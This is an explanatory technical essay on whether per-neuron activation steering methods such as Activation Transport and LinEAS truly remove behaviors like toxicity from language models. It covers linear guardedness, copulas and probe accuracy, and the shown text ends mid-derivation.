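# Whether Matching Each Neuron's Activation Distribution Removes a Behavior from a Network

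## Steering, distributions of activations, and what "removing" can mean

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by altering its internal values while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers use it mostly on language models, the networks behind chatbots, for instance to make a model less toxic or more truthful, or to change how readily it refuses a request. Some steering methods adjust each internal unit separately, shifting the values it takes on unwanted text until their distribution matches that of the values it takes on acceptable text. These methods ignore how the units vary together. Whether they remove the behavior or only make it harder to find depends partly on what information is in that joint variation and partly on what one means by "remove".

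### Activations, steering and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer outputs a vector (a list of numbers). Each entry in the vector corresponds to one neuron, also called a unit or coordinate, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. The next layer takes this vector as input, and the last layer turns its vector into a probability for every possible next token. To get a single number per neuron for a whole sentence, researchers usually average the neuron's activations over the tokens or use its activation on the last token.

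Toxic language makes a convenient running case. Suppose someone collects a few hundred toxic sentences and a few hundred non-toxic ones, runs them all through the model, and records the activations at some layer. The toxic sentences are the source, the inputs that show the unwanted behavior. The non-toxic sentences are the target, the inputs whose activations the method will imitate. The simplest recipe, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe in their survey of the field, takes the average target vector minus the average source vector,

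v = E[h | target] − E[h | source],

and replaces each activation vector h by h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. With α = 1 this corrects the average of every neuron and leaves everything else about its distribution alone. Activation Transport, the method of Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, and its successor LinEAS go further and fit a separate map for each neuron, meant to carry its source distribution onto its target distribution.

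Concept erasure edits representations so that a chosen concept can no longer be predicted from them, whereas steering moves representations from a source concept toward a target one. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, explain that this difference matters for toxicity because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text will not necessarily write non-toxic text, and might even write more toxic text.

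Researchers test what a vector of activations still contains by training a probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input (here, whether the sentence was toxic) from the activations alone. A linear probe bases its prediction on a single score, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A probe with hidden layers can detect more complicated patterns, but it is harder to tell whether those patterns were already in the activations or were constructed by the probe.

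### Two switches

The marginal distribution of a neuron, or marginal for short, is the distribution of its activation taken alone over a set of inputs. The joint distribution is the distribution of the whole vector, which includes how the neurons vary together. The joint distribution fixes all the marginals, but the marginals do not fix the joint distribution. Two on/off units are enough to see this. Suppose that on toxic sentences the units always agree, and on non-toxic sentences they always disagree:

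| Unit A | Unit B | Probability on toxic sentences | Probability on non-toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1/2 | 0 |
| off | off | 1/2 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 | 1/2 |
| off | on | 0 | 1/2 |

Unit A is on half the time in both classes, and so is unit B. Anyone who watches one unit learns nothing about toxicity, however long they watch. Anyone who sees both units knows the class with certainty, from a single sentence. If "on" is 1 and "off" is 0, the means are 1/2 in both classes and the variances are 1/4 in both classes. The whole difference sits in the covariance, which is +1/4 on toxic sentences and −1/4 on non-toxic ones. (Statisticians have a name, the copula, for what a joint distribution contains beyond its marginals.)

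A method that matches each neuron separately changes nothing in this case, because units A and B each already have the right distribution. Every toxic sentence therefore produces exactly the same activations as before.

Real activations are continuous and never this tidy, but the pattern does not depend on switches. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) illustrates it with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane. A two-class linear model cannot separate the classes, although the quadrant a point lies in identifies its class.

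The two switches show that a behavior is not guaranteed to be gone when steering makes every neuron's marginal distribution on source inputs equal to its marginal distribution on target inputs. Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks resemble the two switches. Whether the behavior is gone also depends on what "gone" means.

### Five senses of "removed"

At least five different claims hide behind the word. For the running case they are:

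1. *Rarer output.* On a chosen test set, the steered model produces toxic text less often.
2. *Unresponsive later layers.* The layers after the edit, with their weights as they stand, no longer respond to whatever in the activations marks a sentence as toxic.
3. *Probe failure.* No probe from a stated class, such as the class of all linear probes, predicts toxicity from the edited activations better than a constant guess.
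4. *Independence.* The edited activations have the same joint distribution whether the input was toxic or not, so that nothing whatever can predict toxicity from them.
5. *Permanence.* Neither prompting nor further training brings the behavior back.

Users notice when a behavior appears less often in a model's output, and this is the easiest change to measure, but the result depends on the prompts in the test set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for making language models forget, classifies this change as behavioral suppression and warns that adversarial prompts may recover what ordinary prompts do not. The right output also doesn't show that the model produced it in the ordinary way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) points out that two models can behave alike and compute differently. *Machine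 Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing information from a model from suppressing it in the outputs, and notes that removing it does not guarantee that it will be suppressed. A model retrained from scratch without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him, because models generalize beyond their training data.

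The sense of "removing" that concerns later layers requires dividing the network into an earlier part and a later part. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) treats a model as an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, followed by a classifier, which turns the vector into a prediction. A probe can successfully extract a property from the vector even if the model's own classifier doesn't use that property.

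How far the two can come apart is the subject of a theorem by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They consider the final hidden vector R and the output layer after it, which computes a score for every token, WR + b, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So if moving R along some unit direction v raises all scores by the same amount, the probabilities stay put, and information laid out along v never reaches the output. Suppose the raise is equal for all tokens up to an error of at most ε. Let S be the sensitive concept and μ_S the average position of R along v for a given value of S. Then, with the preceding text given, the information about S in the next token is at most

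ε² Var(μ_S),

while the information about S in R itself is at least

½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²),

where N measures how spread out μ_S is and τ² is the variance of the noise along v, which the proof takes to be Gaussian. The number ε does not occur in the second bound. One can therefore drive the leakage at the output to zero and leave the hidden vector as informative as it was.

A simpler mechanism has the same effect. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, study small networks whose output units compute a score, add a constant called the bias, and output zero whenever the sum is negative. If the bias is lowered far enough, a unit outputs zero on every input. Its score may still rise whenever the feature is present, and in that case restoring the bias, a single number, makes the unit respond to the feature again.

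A probe's failure means little unless the class of probes is stated. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this idea by measuring information relative to a family of predictors, which gives classical mutual information when the family has no limits. For example, an encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents because in principle it determines them, but it is useless to an eavesdropper who lacks both the key and unlimited computing power. Similarly, a weak probe may fail to find information that is present, and Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that one should not draw from a low probe score.

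Independence means that no predictor of any kind can recover toxicity from the edited activations, so every class of probes fails. Later layers also stop responding to toxicity, provided the edited activations are the only route by which it can reach them. But independence does not imply that toxic output becomes rarer. If an edit maps the non-toxic activations onto the distribution of the toxic ones, independence holds perfectly because the two classes now look the same, yet the model responds to every input as if it were toxic. Independence makes toxic output rarer only when the shared distribution is the target one, which here is the non-toxic distribution.

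To remove a capability permanently, a method must prevent prompts and other triggers from recovering it and must also remove the underlying information from the weights. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls a capability concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and erased if none can. The paper acknowledges that light further training can bring back some erased capabilities. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter test. An attacker trains the model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then checks whether it recovers other forgotten facts that can't be guessed from the first set. If it does, those facts were still in the weights.

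Steering cannot pass a test of whether the behavior is gone from the weights, because it does not change what the original weights encode. Anyone who has the model can delete the steering step and immediately restore the behavior. It is unclear whether someone who can only type prompts could also recover it, since an unusual prompt may produce activations unlike any in the source set used to fit the method.

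### Linear guardedness

One version of probe failure has an exact mathematical definition, which Ravfogel and colleagues first gave in terms of usable information. They call a representation guarded against a concept if using the activations to predict the concept lowers the best average log loss achievable within a family of predictors by less than some ε. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, extended the definition to other losses and found a simple test for it.

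Let X be the vector of activations and Z the label, 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic, where both classes have positive probability. A linear predictor outputs b + w·X, with constant b and weight vector w. A loss function scores that output against the true label, and it is convex if the loss at the average of two outputs is never more than the average of their losses. Logistic regression and least squares both use convex losses. The trivially attainable loss is the lowest average loss a predictor can achieve by outputting the same constant for every X. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the trivially attainable loss.

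The theorem is that X linearly guards Z exactly when the class means are equal:

E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0].

An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z. Another is that every linear score has the same average in both classes.

Equal means suffice because the loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss of any linear predictor within one class is at least the loss it would have if it replaced every output with the class average. The class average of b + w·X is b + w·E[X | Z], which is the same for both classes when their means are equal. So the predictor does no better than some constant, and no constant beats the trivially attainable loss.

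For the converse it is enough to look at logistic regression. Let p be the share of toxic sentences. The best constant predictor assigns every sentence the probability p. If no linear predictor improves on it, then a small change of the weights away from w = 0 must not lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to w must vanish there. That derivative is

E[(p − Z)X] = −p(1 − p)(E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]),

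which is zero only if the means agree.

The two switches pass this test because their mean is (1/2, 1/2) in each class. A logistic regression trained on unlimited data would assign every sentence a probability of one half. So a representation can be linearly guarded and still identify the class perfectly. Belrose and colleagues say that they erase only what linear predictors can use. They suspect that removing a concept from all nonlinear predictors without wrecking the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

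The restriction to convex losses also matters, because a linear rule can still classify linearly guarded data with better-than-chance accuracy. For example, the rule "call the sentence toxic if A + B exceeds 1.5" is a linear score with a cutoff. It is right on three of the four equally likely patterns, missing only the toxic sentences with both units off, so its accuracy is 75%. This is possible because counting mistakes is not a convex loss, and standard training would not find this rule. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Suppose a score is 0 on every non-toxic sentence, 1 on three quarters of the toxic sentences and −3 on the rest. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. He and colleagues also warn that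 an eraser equalizes the means on the sample used to fit it, but the means may still differ on new sentences.

A steering method that edits only source inputs and matches every neuron's marginal also makes the class means equal, so by the theorem it achieves linear guardedness. Adding the difference of the means to the source activations achieves this too, so matching the rest of each marginal gives no further protection against linear probes trained with a convex loss. Singh and colleagues prove that this shift is the smallest edit, in average squared distance, among all affine maps of the source (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that make the class means equal.

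## How steering methods match neurons one at a time

Activation Transport makes that shift and also corrects how widely each neuron's values spread. Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple built it for both language models and image generators. The fit for a single neuron is simple enough to do by hand.

### Fitting one neuron

The method averages each neuron's activations over the tokens of a sentence, which Rodríguez and colleagues found more robust than taking the last token or the largest value. Running n toxic and n non-toxic sentences through the model gives each neuron a list of source values a₁, …, aₙ and a list of target values b₁, …, bₙ. In practice n is in the hundreds. The toxic and non-toxic sentences don't need to be paired, because the method only compares the two lists as wholes.

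In one dimension the best map has an exact formula. Let F(a) be the share of source values at or below a, and let Q be the target's quantile function, so that Q(0.9) is the target's 90th percentile. The map is

T*(a) = Q(F(a)).

The map sends the source median to the target median, the source's 90th percentile to the target's, and so on. If the source distribution is continuous, the output has exactly the target distribution, and no other map achieves that with a smaller average squared movement. For two samples of equal size, this means sorting both and sending the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on.

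Storing two whole functions for each of a model's neurons, of which there can be millions, would be expensive. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore settle for a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β, that comes as close as possible to the exact map on the sample. Write a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ for the sorted values and m_a and m_b for the two means. Least squares gives

ω = Σ(a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_b) / Σ(a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)²,

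β = m_b − ω m_a.

This is ordinary regression of the sorted target values on the sorted source values. The paper calls the result Linear-AcT.

Suppose a neuron averages 6, 2, 8 and 4 on four toxic sentences, and 3, 1, 6 and 2 on four non-toxic ones. Sorted, the lists are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 1, 2, 3, 6, with means 5 and 3. The deviations from the means are −3, −1, 1, 3 and −2, −1, 0, 3. This gives ω = (6 + 1 + 0 + 9)/(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 0.8 and β = 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1. The table compares this line with the exact map and two cruder choices.

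| Source value | Exact map | Affine map (0.8a − 1) | Mean shift (a − 2) | Constant (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean of the outputs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance of the outputs | 3.5 | 3.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Squared distance to target | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The last row shows the squared Wasserstein distance, which for two lists of equal length is the average squared gap between their sorted values. It is 4.5 before steering. Shifting the mean reduces it by 4.0, and adjusting the slope as well reduces it by only another 0.2.

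The affine map matches the target mean but generally leaves the variance too small. Its slope is r σ_b/σ_a, where σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of the two lists and r is the correlation between them once sorted. The steered values therefore have variance r²σ_b², which is less than the target variance σ_b² unless r = 1. The correlation is 1 only if the two lists have the same shape up to a shift and a change of scale, as two Gaussian distributions do. In the example, r² is about 0.91, so the steered variance is about 9% too small.

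The two cruder maps correspond to older steering methods. Rodríguez and colleagues show that most of these methods are affine maps with a parameter held fixed. If ω is fixed at 1, the best intercept is m_b − m_a, which gives the mean shift they call Mean-AcT. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a common method, adds the same difference multiplied by a strength. If ω is fixed at 0, the best intercept is m_b, which sets the neuron to a constant. The earlier method Det0 does this to neurons that detect the concept well. AURA, also an earlier method, instead fixes the intercept at 0 and shrinks each neuron's activation according to how well that neuron separates toxic from non-toxic sentences.

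### From one neuron to the whole model

The user sets a strength λ between 0 and 1, and the model replaces a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a). In the example, λ = 1/2 moves an activation of 8 to 6.7, halfway to 5.4. Methods that add a multiple of a fixed vector have no natural endpoint, so their users must search for a good strength for each model and task.

When used to suppress a behavior, the method changes only values between the smallest and largest source values in the sample. Rodríguez and colleagues prefer to leave values outside this range alone because the line is unreliable in the tails, where there are few samples. As a result, the method does not change an activation that is higher than any the neuron produced on the toxic sentences in the sample. In the example, it lowers an activation of 8 to 5.4 but leaves an activation of 9 unchanged. The method drops this restriction when used to induce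 a concept.

Editing an early layer changes the distributions that later maps have to correct, so the method fits the maps one layer at a time. It fits the first layer's maps, runs the sentences again with those maps in place, fits the second layer's maps to the new activations, and continues upward. This steered more effectively than fitting every layer from the unedited model. Both the toxic and the non-toxic sentences pass through the maps already fitted, so from the second layer on, the target differs slightly from what non-toxic text produces in the unedited model. Applying the maps to both imitates ordinary use, where the steering acts on every input, although some later methods, such as *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), vary the strength from input to input.

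### The near-tie on toxicity

To measure toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues had two models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. A trained classifier and another language model each scored the continuations. To see how much steering harmed the models' general performance, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text (how badly the model predicts it, so lower is better) and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

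| Model and method | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by judge | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

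Both methods cut toxicity, as measured by the classifier, by a factor of four to eight. Correcting every neuron's spread as well as its mean did not measurably reduce toxicity further, and on Gemma2-2B it raised perplexity slightly more than correcting the means alone. The spreads did need correcting, since Rodríguez and colleagues show that many neurons in Gemma2-2B have different standard deviations on toxic and non-toxic sentences.

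This may be because the later layers respond mainly to the means, or because the test is too coarse. About five continuations in a thousand are still toxic on Gemma2-2B, and the methods differ by only a fifth of a continuation per thousand, much less than the variation between runs. On other tasks the slope seems to help a little. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Linear-AcT raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0%, against 25.1% for Mean-AcT. When used to make the model write about a given concept such as football, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, as expected from the theory, while Mean-AcT needed about 2.5.

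Neither method tries to match the dependence between neurons, so their tie is not evidence that this dependence is unimportant or that finer matching in general is pointless.

### Training all the layers together

Fitting layers in sequence lets each map account for the maps before it but not for its own effect on the layers after it. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, blame this for steering that generalizes poorly to new text. Their alternative, which appeared in final form at the NeurIPS conference as *LinEAS* (2025), still gives each neuron one slope and one intercept, but it chooses all of them at once by gradient descent. The loss is

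C = Σ_ℓ Σ_j W₂²(U_ℓj, V_ℓj),

where U_ℓj holds the values of neuron j in layer ℓ on toxic sentences with the steering on, V_ℓj holds its values on non-toxic sentences in the untouched model, and W₂² is the squared distance from the last row of the worked example. A first-layer slope that upsets the tenth layer now raises the loss, and training corrects it. An optional penalty pushes slopes toward 1 and intercepts toward 0, so that most neurons stay as they were.

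This loss is a restricted version of the sliced Wasserstein distance. The usual version projects the activation vectors onto many random directions, computes a one-dimensional distance along each, and averages the results. Random directions mix neurons, so the average depends on how neurons vary together. LinEAS uses only the neuron axes. For the two switches in the earlier example, the distance along each axis is zero, even though the direction A + B separates the two classes, since A + B is always 1 on non-toxic sentences and either 0 or 2 on toxic ones.

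Dependence between neurons in one layer can affect the fit through the marginals of a later layer. If a neuron in the next layer computes something like A + B, its marginal differs between the classes, and the loss includes that difference. However, the maps available to correct it still act on one neuron at a time.

A distance between whole activation vectors can also capture the dependence between neurons. However, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which restates the LinEAS method, reports that summing one-neuron distances gave a more robust loss and better steering than Sinkhorn divergences, which compare whole vectors. This is plausible for small samples, where a distance in thousands of dimensions is mostly noise. It doesn't settle whether the dependence would be worth matching if it could be estimated well.

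Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted the maps on very small samples, 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments, over 1,000 training steps. The released code for *LinEAS* uses the same settings. On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Linear-AcT fitted on the same data reached 1.60%. On Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of harder prompts, LinEAS lowered the rate from 13.4% to 4.0%, compared with 7.8% for Linear-AcT. LinEAS also raised perplexity from 14.79 to 15.46 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.0% to 52.2%. Each method used the type of layer where it worked best, with LinEAS acting after normalization layers and Linear-AcT on the output of the attention blocks, so part of LinEAS's advantage may come from this difference.

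Toxicity was harder to remove from the smaller model, Qwen-1.5B. LinEAS lowered its rate on RealToxicityPrompts from 3.00% to 1.07%, but on the harder prompts in TET it lowered the rate only from 23.1% to 12.7%, leaving more than half of the toxicity. Fine-tuning the same model with reinforcement learning on the same sentences lowered the TET rate to 7.9%, with almost no loss on MMLU. The comparison favored fine-tuning because its reward came from the classifier that scored the test. Fine-tuning also took 5,940 seconds, against 564 for LinEAS and 16 for Linear-AcT. Still, the result shows that the model could function with less toxicity than LinEAS left.

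In the same experiments, plain mean-difference steering with CAA at every layer of Gemma2-2B reduced toxicity to 0.80%, about as low as LinEAS, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy to 26.9%, roughly the level of guessing among four options. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues remark that random sentences are not toxic, so a low toxicity score can also mean that steering has damaged the model.

### Weighting the examples

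These fits all count every sentence equally, though some sentences are much better examples of toxicity than others. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, weight the sentences with influence functions. An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if one sentence counted for more in its training. Here the behavior is the model's preference for completions that express the concept over completions that don't. Each sentence gets a separate score at each layer, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

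Sorting still works with unequal weights. A sentence with weight 0.4 takes up 40% of the quantile scale, so its value pairs with several values on the other list instead of one, and the slope becomes the covariance under that pairing divided by the variance of the source values. Dixon and colleagues apply the weights both to the closed-form fit (IF-Act) and to the jointly trained one (IF-LinEAS). They used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, far more than the 32 of each in the LinEAS experiments. On TET prompts, with the classifier as scorer, they found:

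| Model and method | Toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 13.3% | 32.3 | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Linear-AcT | 4.8% | 32.4 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IF-Act | 1.8% | 51.6 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, LinEAS | 3.6% | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IF-LinEAS | 3.3% | 34.6 | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 23.2% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Linear-AcT | 16.6% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
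| Llama-3.2-3B, IF-Act | 15.9% | 34.7 | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LinEAS | 12.0% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IF-LinEAS | 11.2% | 25.1 | 55.4% |

The weighted closed form achieves low toxicity on Gemma but greatly reduces general ability. On Llama, it reduces general ability even more and barely lowers toxicity. Weighting improves LinEAS by less than a point on these prompts, with little loss of general ability. On the paper's main toxicity measure, which uses a language model as judge, weighting lowers LinEAS's toxicity more, from 9.5% to 1.8% on Gemma and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama. When the methods are fitted on thousands of sentences, the advantage of joint training over Linear-AcT shrinks on Gemma but remains clear on Llama.

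When the aim is suppression, the weights go on the toxic sentences, and this has a side effect on linear guardedness. The closed form then carries the *weighted* toxic mean onto the non-toxic mean. If m_w is the weighted mean, the ordinary mean of the steered toxic values comes out at

m_b + ω(m_a − m_w),

which misses m_b whenever the weighting has moved the mean. In the worked example, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the source values 2, 4, 6 and 8 raise the mean from 5 to 6, and the steered toxic average then lands below the target average of 3 by the amount of the slope. So even if only toxic inputs receive the edit, the class means differ afterwards, and by the theorem on linear guardedness a linear probe can do better than a constant guess. On Gemma, IF-Act thus produced the least toxic text on these prompts while giving up a guarantee that the plain mean shift provides on its fitting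 sample.

### Why treat neurons separately

Rodríguez and colleagues give practical reasons for matching neurons one at a time. The map must take few resources to learn and store, and it must run fast enough not to slow the model down. An affine map on each neuron works well because one can fold it into a neighboring linear layer with no extra computation at run time, provided it applies to all values and not only those in the observed range. In a layer of 2,000 neurons, the separate maps need 4,000 numbers, while a general affine map, which lets every neuron's output depend on all the others, needs about four million.

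Sample size is the more serious obstacle. Estimates of transport maps get rapidly worse as the dimension grows, and the layer-by-layer procedure compounds the errors because each fit starts from the outputs of earlier maps. Even covariances are hard to estimate. The sample covariance matrix of 32 sentences has rank at most 31, so in a layer of 2,000 neurons it shows no variation along at least 1,969 independent directions. Methods that match covariances exist, but they have to work around this problem.

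These reasons leave open whether dependence between neurons matters for toxicity. Rodríguez and colleagues list the independence of activations among the "simplifications adopted for compute and memory reasons" and say they plan to explore nonlinear maps and joint distributions.

### What stays unmatched within a single neuron

These methods don't fully match each neuron's marginal distribution. When a steered model still writes toxic text, the cause could therefore be the remaining mismatch in individual neurons, a mismatch in the joint distribution, or both.

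A straight line can move and stretch a distribution but can't change its shape. If a neuron is near zero on most toxic sentences and very high on a few, while its values on non-toxic sentences form a symmetric hump, no slope and intercept will turn one distribution into the other. Rodríguez and colleagues observe that activations in current models mostly have a single peak, so a line is a fair approximation, and they leave distributions with several peaks out of scope. A distribution with one peak can still be skewed or have a long tail, like the four target values in the worked example.

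Averaging over tokens also hides differences within a sentence. Dixon and colleagues describe both Activation Transport and LinEAS as fitting their maps to sentence averages, but the model computes with the activations of individual tokens. For example, a neuron might have activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on a four-token toxic sentence, and 2, 2, 2 and 2 on a four-token non-toxic one. Both averages are 2. If the averages follow the same distribution in both classes, the fitted map doesn't change the neuron's activations, and the 8 reaches the next layer. A later layer could then recognize toxicity from this neuron alone. Averages also vary less than single tokens do, so a range taken from averages will tend to exclude the most extreme token values, which are the most likely to matter.

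The fitting data also differs from the text that the model later processes. LinEAS fits its maps on 64 internet comments, while the tests have the model continue prompts from other collections. A neuron's distributions may well differ on the continuations even if they match on the comments. Layers that the method doesn't edit have no maps, and a loss summed over thousands of neurons can reach its minimum while many of them are still some way from their targets.

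Any of these gaps could explain why Qwen-1.5B stayed toxic on 12.7% of hard prompts under LinEAS. Before attributing leftover toxicity to dependence among neurons, whether across the layer or from one token to the next, one would have to measure each neuron's distance from its target on fresh text, token by token, and close the remaining gaps with something like the exact quantile map. Only toxicity that remained after this correction would suggest that dependence was the cause.

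## What per-neuron matching leaves unchanged

Suppose a method gave each neuron exactly the same distribution on steered toxic text as on untouched non-toxic text. The two classes could still differ in how the neurons vary together. Copula theory gives the exact size of this remaining difference, which can be used to compute the accuracy of the best possible probe.

### Sklar's theorem

Let X = (X₁, …, X_d) be the activations of a layer with d neurons on a random toxic input, and let F_j(x) be the probability that neuron j's activation is at most x. The quantile rank of an activation is U_j = F_j(X_j), so an activation at its neuron's 90th percentile has rank 0.9. If the neuron's distribution is continuous, meaning that no single value has positive probability, then the rank is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever shape the distribution had. The ranks therefore contain no trace of the marginals.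 The copula is their joint distribution function:

C(u₁, …, u_d) = P(U₁ ≤ u₁, …, U_d ≤ u_d).

Sklar's theorem, which goes back to a 1959 paper by the mathematician Abe Sklar, is that every joint distribution function H with marginals F₁, …, F_d has the form

H(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

for some copula C. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals in this way gives a valid joint distribution. In words, a joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula, and one can replace either part without touching the other.

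The proof for continuous variables uses the fact that X_j ≤ x_j exactly when U_j ≤ F_j(x_j), except on an event of probability zero. The probability that all d inequalities hold is therefore C(F_1(x_1), …, F_d(x_d)). The copula is also unique. Each F_j is continuous and so takes every value strictly between 0 and 1, which means the equation determines C at every point of the cube.

When densities exist, the joint density is the product of the marginal densities and a copula density c:

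h(x₁, …, x_d) = c(u₁, …, u_d) · f₁(x₁) ⋯ f_d(x_d), with u_j = F_j(x_j).

The neurons are independent exactly when c equals 1 everywhere.

Units that are only on or off don't have a unique copula. For the two switches, each F_j takes only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, so the equation fixes C only at points with those coordinates. The one informative point is (1/2, 1/2), where C is the probability that both units are off. This is 1/2 on toxic sentences and 0 on non-toxic ones, so the classes differ whichever copulas one picks. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) illustrates the lack of uniqueness by plotting two different copulas for a single pair of on/off variables. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, considers this a smaller problem than the fact that the fixed points themselves depend on the marginals, so that for discrete variables the copula no longer separates dependence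 from marginals.

### Increasing maps keep the copula

A per-neuron steering method replaces each X_j with T_j(X_j). If every T_j is strictly increasing, the steered vector has the same copula as the original one, because a map that keeps values in order can't change their ranks. To see this, let F̃_j be the distribution function of the steered neuron. Then

F̃_j(T_j(x)) = P(T_j(X_j) ≤ T_j(x)) = P(X_j ≤ x) = F_j(x).

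Substituting X_j for x shows that the steered activation has the same rank as the original activation on every input. The copula is the joint distribution of the ranks, so it stays the same. Nelsen (2006) proves this for two variables in a textbook on copulas, and one of his exercises covers the exact quantile map Q(F(a)).

The match doesn't have to be exact to preserve the copula, as long as the map applied to each neuron is strictly increasing. An affine map with a positive slope is strictly increasing, so shifting the mean or fully correcting the spread preserves the copula. So does the partial edit (1 − λ)a + λT(a) at any strength λ, provided T is increasing. This applies only to the edited layer. Later layers mix neurons, so an edit at one layer can change the copula at the next.

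Per-neuron maps can change the correlation between two neurons even when they leave the copula unchanged. Affine maps with positive slopes preserve correlation, but curved maps generally don't. For example, if two Gaussian neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, replacing each activation a with eᵃ lowers the correlation to 0.71 without changing any ranks. *Invariant correlation under marginal transforms* (2023) studies the special pairs of variables whose correlation stays the same under such maps. So a change in correlation after steering a layer with curved maps doesn't show that the steering altered the dependence between neurons.

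### The distance that remains

Now compare steered toxic activations with untouched non-toxic ones. Let G₁, …, G_d be the marginals of the non-toxic activations, and let C_S and C_T be the copulas of the source (toxic) and target (non-toxic) activations before steering. Exact matching gives the toxic activations the marginals G_j but leaves them with the copula C_S. The two joint distribution functions are then

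C_S(G₁(x₁), …, G_d(x_d)) and C_T(G₁(x₁), …, G_d(x_d)).

If the marginals are continuous, the values G_j(x_j) cover the whole inside of the cube, so the two functions agree everywhere if and only if C_S = C_T. Exact per-neuron matching therefore makes the activations independent of toxicity if and only if the two classes had the same copula before matching.

When the copulas do agree, quantile matching on each coordinate carries one joint distribution onto the other with the smallest possible average squared Euclidean distance, as Alfonsi and Jourdain (2013) prove in *A remark on the optimal transport between two probability measures*. The sum of one-neuron distances that LinEAS minimizes then equals the squared Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions.

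To measure what remains, take the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of vectors. It equals half the integral of the absolute difference between their densities. After exact matching, both densities contain the factor g₁(x₁) ⋯ g_d(x_d), and substituting u_j = G_j(x_j) absorbs it. This leaves

TV = ½ ∫ |c_S(u) − c_T(u)| du,

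where the integral runs over the cube. The remaining distance is therefore the distance between the two copulas, and the marginals no longer matter.

This distance determines how well a probe can do. A probe calls an activation vector toxic if it lies in some region A. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is

½P_S(A) + ½(1 − P_T(A)) = ½ + ½(P_S(A) − P_T(A)),

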